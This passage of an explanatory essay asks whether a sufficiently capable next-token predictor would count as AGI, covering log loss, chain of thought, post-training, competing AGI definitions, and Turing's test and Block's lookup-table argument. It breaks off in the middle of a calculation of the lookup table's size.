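# Would a sufficiently capable next-token predictor be artificial general intelligence?

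## What is a next-token predictor, and what exactly is in dispute?

A next-token predictor is a system that takes in the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start their training on this task. Developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text from web pages, books and computer code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the text that actually came next. These models now write software and prove theorems, and people disagree about how much of this ability comes from the prediction task and how much further that task could take them. Some hold that a system that predicted text well enough would have to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, whatever its design. Others reply that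 prediction is different from thinking, no matter how accurate it is, or that this kind of training stops producing improvements before the important abilities appear.

The term AGI is older than the models. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for one of Ben Goertzel's books. Those two sources defined it differently, and more competing definitions have appeared since.

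### Tokens and log loss

Language models process and generate text as tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna".

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was predicting text in this way in 1948. To imitate English, he opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had last written, and copied the word that came after it. The method produces strings that sound like English for a few words at a time. It breaks down with longer contexts, because most sequences of even a few words have never occurred anywhere. When Williamson was writing, for example, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". A good predictor must therefore assign sensible probabilities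 to continuations of text that nobody has written before, which neural networks can do and counting past occurrences cannot.

Working one token at a time looks like a handicap, but in principle it costs nothing. By the product rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A system with the right probability for every next token has, by the same stroke, the right probability for every sentence, proof and book. Conversely, if it misjudges whole texts, it must be misjudging some token along the way.

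The usual measure of error in training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it gave that token only 0.01, the loss is about 6.6 bits. Raschka's *Next token prediction* uses natural logarithms and gets 0.693 and 4.605 for the same two cases. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Losses add up along a text. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a total loss of 1 + 3.3 + 2.3 = 6.6 bits, which is also the loss for the whole phrase at its joint probability of 0.01.

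Log loss penalizes false confidence. Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. A predictor that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per toss. One that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.3 bits when tails does, or about 1.7 bits on average. No strategy can do better than 1 bit per toss on average, because a fair coin is that unpredictable. Information theorists call this minimum the entropy of the source, and every source of text has one.

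The ideal predictor in this debate is an imagined system with unlimited computation that gives every continuation its correct probability. It can predict with certainty anything that can be calculated from the text so far, however long the calculation, but it cannot predict how a coin toss will land.

Ray Solomonoff gave one such ideal a mathematical form. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the text so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and averages their forecasts. Its main guarantee, set out by Chedid (2026) in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, is that if a computable process generates the text, the predictor gives any string at least a fixed fraction c of its true probability. Its total excess loss over a predictor that knows the true process therefore never exceeds log₂(1/c) bits, however long the text runs. Solomonoff's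 predictor is incomputable, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually produce the text or run forever without doing so. Any predictor that people can build is bounded in size, data and computation.

### One forward pass, and many

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. To make a prediction, a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

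In training, the whole text is known in advance, so one pass can score the predictions at every position. A chunk of five tokens gives four predictions, each based only on the tokens before the one being predicted. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. No human has to label anything, since the correct answer is always the next token in the text. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts this stage of one current model's training at about 12 trillion tokens.

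A language model generates text in a loop, which researchers call autoregressive generation. Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* starts with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate routine picks one, either the most probable or a random draw. If it picks a comma, the routine appends the comma to the prompt and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until a stop token or a length limit ends the process.

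In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) warn against conflating training with generation. During training the network always continues real text, whereas during generation it continues its own text, including any mistakes. The popular complaint that errors accumulate as a model writes is about generation. It assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, but whether training does so is a separate question.

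The loop also changes what a model can compute. Within one forward pass, information can move through only as many steps as there are layers. A longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers, uses this to carry partial results from one pass to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision can solve only problems that a weak class of shallow circuits can solve if it has no chain, but that with a chain of T steps it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve.

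He and colleagues tested the point on a task that requires step-by-step work, multiplying a long sequence of elements of a finite group (a set with a rule for combining any two members). Small transformers that had learned to write down the running product solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. When the researchers erased these written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. On two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME, the same erasure lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. The benchmark result is weaker evidence about what is possible, because nobody knows how well the best single pass could do on those problems, but it does show how heavily these models depend on what they have written. A claim that "a next-token predictor cannot do this" may therefore be true of a single prediction but not of repeated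 predictions in a loop.

### Pure predictors and post-trained models

A pure predictor is a model trained only to lower its log loss on a fixed body of text. Developers call this stage pre-training and its product a base model, which few people use. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of the same small model respond to "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base model treats the words as text to continue, while the version with later training treats them as a request.

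That later training is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. In the first, developers show the model examples of good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token with the same log loss, but on selected texts, and often only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This departs further from prediction because there is no given next token to match. BorisTheBrave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, concludes that after this stage the model is no longer trying to predict a token in any meaningful sense.

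Some developers publish models from several points along this path, which makes the distinction easy to see. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base and post-trained models, includes three lines of models trained from the same base model, OLMo 3 7B. One was built for explicit reasoning, another for conversation, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown example answers. Only the base model is a pure next-token predictor.

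Even so, "pure" describes only the training objective, and a pure predictor may have been trained on text that its developers picked to teach problem-solving. The final phase of Solar Open 2's pre-training, for example, added data on reasoning and on the work of AI agents.

### Three meanings of one phrase

"Next-token predictor" can refer to a training objective, an output format, or an alleged way of thinking. A modern chatbot's training began with next-token prediction but went on to other methods. The chatbot still produces its output one token at a time. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that reasoning models run the same autoregressive loop as their predecessors and differ from them in training. Neither the training nor the output format establishes how the network arrives at its probabilities.

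People often shift between meanings of "next-token predictor" when they argue. Some infer that a model cannot look ahead because it emits one token at a time. BorisTheBrave replies that a driver makes only one turn at a time but may have planned the whole route before setting off. Others infer from the training objective that a model is really just trying to predict the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to saying that people doing arithmetic are really trying to reproduce, because evolution selected their brains for reproduction. For both people and models, knowing what process shaped the system does not settle what goes on inside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for inferring that a system lacks some capacity merely because its workings can be described in less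 flattering terms.

Exposing the slide does not show that models think. More careful sceptics supply the missing premise, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sorts their arguments into two kinds. Some sceptics argue that training on human text already explains everything a model writes, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. Others argue that understanding requires the right kind of history, so a system that learned to guess words does not understand language, even if it produces the same sentences as a speaker who learned language among other speakers and does understand it. Philosophers who start from the same facts also disagree. Murray Shanahan finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before. Grzankowski (2024) argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that describing the models only in terms of prediction underrates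 them.

### The three questions

Separating the questions in this dispute makes much of it clearer. The conceptual question is whether a predictor with the right abilities would count as AGI. Experiments on current models cannot answer it, because the abilities are assumed for the sake of argument.

The question about the limit is whether perfect prediction would require those abilities. In an example that suggests it would, Williamson hides one token in a proof from a graduate textbook of algebraic geometry. Any mathematician can tell that the missing token names a point, but only someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly sure which point. Mathematical knowledge therefore helps to predict some tokens. How far such examples extend, and whether they cover everything people mean by general intelligence, is open to argument.

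The practical question is whether real training produces the abilities. An ideal predictor has them if the task requires them, but a bounded one may fall well short. As Williamson notes, the loss falls regularly as developers enlarge the model and its data, roughly as L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, L∞ is the entropy of the text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula predicts the loss, but not which abilities come with it.

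A person can answer yes to the first two questions and no to the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting internet text can require more than human intelligence. One commenter agreed that a perfect text predictor would have to be "very smart and smart in a very weird way", but saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever get that good, given any realistic size and supply of training text. The commenter did not discuss what counts as AGI, but could consistently have added that a perfect predictor would qualify. Someone with this view already agrees with Yudkowsky about what perfect prediction would require, and would need evidence about actual networks, rather than examples of ever harder prediction tasks, to change their mind.

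That evidence is complicated by the fact that the practical question could be about training by prediction alone or about training as developers now do it. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the question about prediction alone was already "academic in 2024", since developers had by then turned to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But that question still matters to anyone who wants to know what prediction itself contributes. For that purpose, a post-trained model's success counts only if the contribution of its prediction stage can be separated from that of the rest of its training.

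## Do definitions of AGI say how the system must be built?

Few definitions of AGI would exclude a next-token predictor because of its design. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition might, because it required a system to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", as well as to reason with general knowledge and do industrial and military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. A predictor much simpler than a brain would fail the first condition however well it met the others. John Searle's 1980 notion of "strong AI" also depends on what goes on inside the machine, because it requires a program that literally understands. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, including these two, and found that most concern only what a system can accomplish.

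Functional definitions of AGI set conditions on what a system can do, not on how it works or how it was built. Someone who accepts such a definition cannot deny that a system is AGI merely because it is a next-token predictor. The system must still have the abilities the definition requires, and several definitions list abilities that a pure predictor may lack.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest functional definition is a mathematical one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a single idea: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

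Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: any rule that takes the history of an interaction and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability to each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
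- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to give a higher average score to agents that prefer the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

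Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to the agent's internal workings, and they state that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, not because it relies on brute-force search.

A predictor, however, has no score until something turns its probabilities into actions, and the score depends on how that is done. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two fair coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. An ideal predictor gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to zero, one and two heads. A player who always guesses the most probable number wins half the rounds. A player who draws each guess at random from those probabilities, much as a language model often draws its next token, wins only 3/8 of the rounds, so the first player earns a third more from the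 same perfect forecasts.

The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical one called AIXI. It predicts by Solomonoff's method, extended to a world that responds to actions, and then searches possible futures for the action with the greatest expected reward. A perfect predictor would still need this search, because the score also depends on which actions the agent chooses.

The same 2007 paper considers Matthew Mahoney's proposal to test intelligence by text compression instead of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, since a token given probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, which is its log loss. At the time, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while the estimate from people's guesses was about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter accepted that a program that compressed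 dialogue extremely well could pass a Turing test. But they reported the objection that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI, and noted that much of what a young child knows about dealing with the world would help little in compressing an encyclopedia.

The measure is hard to use in practice because no program can compute K. Legg and Veness later worked on a version that people could use as a test, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The exact formula clarifies what would count as success for a predictor, but cannot be used to confirm that a predictor has succeeded.

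### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition also does not specify how the system must be built. Morris and colleagues counted that as a strength, as well as its use of economic value as a yardstick. But they objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence or artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that legal or social obstacles might keep a system from doing a job it is capable of doing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that such definitions reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones.

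"Autonomous" is the hardest part of the Charter's definition for a pure predictor to meet. Such a model could write an excellent legal brief or program when prompted. To do a whole job, it would also have to identify what needs doing, work with files and other people, and continue for weeks without someone writing the next prompt. Developers can wrap a model in software that runs it repeatedly and carries out the commands it writes. Because the Charter refers to "systems", the wrapped model could qualify even if the bare predictor would not.

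### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on its generality, which is the range of tasks it can do, and its performance, which is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. No public system had yet reached Competent AGI, the level they judged the best match for most earlier uses of "AGI".

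"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes six principles for defining AGI, the first of which is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Under this principle, an AGI need not think or understand as people do, and need not be conscious. The reasoning is partly practical, since researchers can measure performance but have no agreed test for consciousness. The paper allows that progress in examining the inside of neural networks might one day make measures of process relevant to definitions of AGI. The principle therefore leaves open whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence.

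They also hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not a prerequisite, so a text-only system remains eligible. Metacognitive abilities, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, are prerequisites. Autonomy has a separate scale, from no use of AI through tools and collaborators to fully autonomous agents. A highly capable system that only answered questions could therefore be AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

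The scheme from Morris and colleagues is weakest on generality, because it does not settle which tasks count or how many a system must master. They suggested only that the proportion would be very high but probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed a graded scale of generality for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticised the earlier scheme for treating every system as either "narrow" or "general". A text predictor with wide knowledge but no lasting memory fits neither category well.

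### Is language enough for generality?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. They cited language models' ability to discuss many topics, work in several languages, and pick up tasks from a few examples or none. Morris and colleagues replied that generality also requires some standard of performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough.

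Agüera y Arcas restated his case in 2026, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of intelligence as independent. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. On this view, people who won't call a machine AGI until it outperforms experts have confused AGI with superintelligence.

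Agüera y Arcas also explains why training on one narrow task could produce a general system. Predicting the next word requires grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, and he suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" in computer science, where an efficient method for any NP-complete problem would yield efficient methods for a whole class of problems. There is no comparable theorem for "AGI-complete". Humans seem to be a counterexample, because people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between their linguistic and reasoning abilities.

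His answer removes the analogy as an objection, but it does not show how far mastery of language extends. He also notes that today's models call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. A model that sends arithmetic to a calculator is using language well, and doing so makes the whole system more capable. But the calculator does the arithmetic, so the result is little evidence of what the predictor could do alone.

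### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To make this comparison concrete, the paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. It adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people and gives each ability a weight of 10%. A score of 100% means AGI. The October 2025 results for two OpenAI models were as follows, in percentage points out of ten for each ability.

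| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The models scored highest on the abilities that benefit most from large amounts of training text. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the totals describe 2025. The zeros for long-term storage matter more here than the totals. The storage tests use everyday requests, such as recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day, summarising the ending of a novel draft from yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard agreed that week. A model with fixed weights (parameters that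 stop changing when training ends) keeps nothing from a conversation unless the words are still in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They warn that even a system with a total of 90% would be severely impaired if its storage score were zero, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

Under the published weights, a predictor that handled only text and kept nothing between conversations could score at most about 62%. It would lose the 20 points for sight and hearing, the 8 of 10 working memory points that involve sounds and images, and the 10 points for storage. Some of that shortfall has little to do with next-token prediction, since developers can turn images and sounds into tokens too.

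The loss for storage is not clear-cut. An ideal predictor uses all the text so far, so if that text includes yesterday's conversation, it can recall the address perfectly without any change to its weights. Real models have limited input, and longer inputs take more computation. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long inputs in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion". They argue that it is inefficient and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and suggest that a proper memory might continually adjust the model's weights. They also criticize using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall.

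Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, dated March 2026 and posted that May, treats such aids differently. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They say the list describes what a system can do, not how it does it. For memory in particular, they want to measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. A predictor with a well-organised notebook could therefore do well on memory.

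Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures only its ability to search. They propose giving the human participants the same tools. In a footnote on learning, they add that robust systems should retain new knowledge and skills over time, not only learn during training or from the current input.

The two groups disagree about notebooks partly over performance and partly over mechanism. The test items of Hendrycks and colleagues measure behaviour, so a system would pass them if external notes let it recall and apply what it had learned over several weeks as reliably as an adult does. If they still called its memory an illusion, they would be requiring a particular kind of mechanism. Their objection is sound as long as the notes work less well than built-in memory.

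Neither framework requires a system to match the best human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all such adults. Their definition has no economic condition, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored below the sample's median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. Their paper contains only hypothetical profiles, and they judge that existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition have large gaps.

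Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe a correlation between abilities rather than the number of them, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer examined 19 language models with complete results on five benchmarks and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40 to 60% in typical human data. By that criterion, language models have shown general intelligence for years. But this is weak evidence that any of them is AGI, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which is enough to produce strong correlations. Krakauer acknowledges this, and also that the models share much of their training data.

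### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it has had and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. He rejects performance as the measure, calling skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He insists on controlling for experience because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled at any task without making it able to cope with anything new. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) restates his formal measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

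This definition sets no condition on architecture, but it can distinguish two systems whose present behaviour is identical. Suppose two predictors give the same probabilities for every text, but one learned from a thousand times as much data. They have the same skills, but by this definition the one that needed less data is more intelligent. To classify a "sufficiently capable" predictor, one would therefore also have to know its training history or watch it learn something new.

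How efficiently a model learns depends on what counts as its experience. A trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input. This is very efficient learning if only those examples count, but not if the trillions of tokens it saw in training count too. The same problem arises to a lesser degree with people, who are born with useful structure from evolution. For that reason, Chollet's measure includes starting knowledge as well as experience.

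The AGI researcher Joscha Bach has a related objection to calling today's machines general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for even the simplest query. He would expect it to be "much more compact than us" and to learn and reason better after reading far less.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the part about computing power. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency an important engineering goal but not part of intelligence. Their own measure partly supports the part about data, because an agent that needs fewer observations to understand its environment starts collecting rewards sooner. But this concerns how fast the finished agent learns, and its score doesn't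 depend on how much text its developers used to make it. Bach's complaint about reading the internet therefore counts against a predictor only under a definition like Chollet's.

### What a predictor would still need

The table sets out what each definition measures and where a pure predictor might fall short.

| Definition | What it measures | Condition on mechanism | What a pure predictor may lack |
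|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Reasoning and work that needs human intelligence | Complexity and speed of a human brain | Brain-like complexity |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | None | A way to choose actions that earn reward |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | None | Autonomy; means to act |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Efficiency in acquiring skills | None on design, but prior knowledge and experience count | Economical use of data |
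| Morris and colleagues | Breadth and level of skill, compared with skilled adults | None | Learning new tasks; knowing when to ask for help |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Breadth of tasks | None | Nothing: they counted the models of 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | None stated, though they distrust substitutes for memory | Lasting memory; sight and hearing |
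| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | None | Retained learning; planning and control of actions |

Developers can try to add most of the entries in the last column without changing the predictor. Software can run a model in a loop and give it access to a computer, and stored notes can carry information from one conversation to the next. Whether such additions are good enough is an empirical question. But if a system's training was wasteful, nothing added afterwards can change that.

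If a predictor meets a definition of AGI only when it is given a loop, tools and a notebook, then the whole system is AGI by that definition. Claiming that the predictor itself is AGI requires a further argument about how much of the system's work the predictor does.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

AGI has so many definitions that anyone can choose one after seeing what a model can do. The issue became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model. A year earlier, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had argued that people seem to agree because they use the same word, and that their disputes reflect different values as well as different evidence. They recommended that researchers replace AGI as their guiding goal with several specific goals.

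Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper of June 2026, keeps the term but proposes a procedure for judging claims that use it. Before deciding whether a system is AGI, evaluators would grade the chosen definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it yields a test whose outcome competent people would agree on;
- whether it fixes a broad range of tasks in advance, or requires success in conditions the system was not prepared for;
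- whether it is explicit about autonomy, in either direction;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as a median adult or an expert;
- whether the threshold stays comparable over time, with no changes after the results are known.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, and who may certify or revise it. None of the five criteria concerns how the system works, so the procedure would not count a predictor's design against it.

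Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to test the common argument that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance at selected tasks could support that conclusion, and that type of definition scored low on four of the five criteria. The ten-ability test did not support it, because a system must match the adult across all ten abilities and the models had gaps. Chollet's approach did not support it either, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI competition had solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. The Levels of AGI scheme placed the systems it had assessed at its Emerging level, and OpenAI's definition could not settle the question without evidence about how much human work AI could replace.

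These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they may not hold for the models of late 2026. Aguilera Briones selected, grouped and graded the definitions alone, and says that independent evaluators still need to try the criteria. Even if those evaluators agreed on every grade, they would have no rule for choosing between a definition that counts lasting memory and one that does not. Aguilera Briones regards that choice as a matter of public governance, to be argued openly with each party's interests on record.

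## Is the right behaviour enough for intelligence?

Even if a next-token predictor met a functional definition of AGI, someone could deny that it was intelligent. Philosophers have argued about whether behaviour is enough for intelligence since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation.

### Turing's test

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The machine passes if the judge does no better than chance over repeated trials. Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion" (quoted in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, The New Atlantis). He thought passing was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might think in a way so unlike a human's that any judge would spot it.

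Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, highlights a simpler version of the test that Turing described in a 1952 BBC interview. A jury questions one contestant at a time, and some contestants are people, so jurors cannot play safe by always answering "machine". Turing had also predicted that an average interrogator would one day have at most a 70% chance of identifying the contestant correctly after five minutes. Language models have far exceeded this prediction. Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, reports that judges in a March 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

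That result depends as much on the judges as on the model. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this story to argue that a definition of intelligence should not depend on how gullible people are.

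Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He redefined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In a thought experiment, a very large team picks out all those in which the second speaker's replies make sense and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

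The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the tape for recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. Its replies are always sensible because the team recorded only sensible conversations. But the machine only matches strings, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

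Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so his brilliant play is not evidence that he is brilliant.

Block objects to the poverty of the machine's processing, not to its having been designed. The same machine would be just as stupid, he says, if it had come about by cosmic accident. But he accepts that a designed machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children's intelligence is their own although their parents did much to produce it. He also doesn't require machines to think as humans do. If Martians behaved as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

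The case applies to ideal predictors as well as to conversation. An ideal predictor is defined only by the probabilities it gives, so a program that only looked up the correct next-token probabilities in a table covering every possible text would qualify. Perfect prediction therefore does not logically guarantee that the predictor does anything like thinking.

Shieber, a computer scientist who defends Turing's test, accepts that Block is right in principle. He says that people who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a schoolboy can fake the symptoms. Those who accept it compare intelligence to fluency in Italian. Nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because being able to speak that way is what fluency means. Block's table has all the symptoms of intelligence without the cause. But the table is imaginary, and Shieber asks how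 much we can learn from it about machines that could exist.

### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most possible sequences of words are gibberish, and a lookup table of conversations could leave them out, but it would still be enormous. Block considers an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

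Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a table could keep talking. He assumed that each word of ordinary English carries only about 5 bits of information, which excludes nearly all the gibberish, and that people speak 200 words a minute. Conversation then produces 16.7 bits a second, so the number of conversations the table must cover doubles almost 17 times every second. If the table needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, a store of N bits lasts for

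t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

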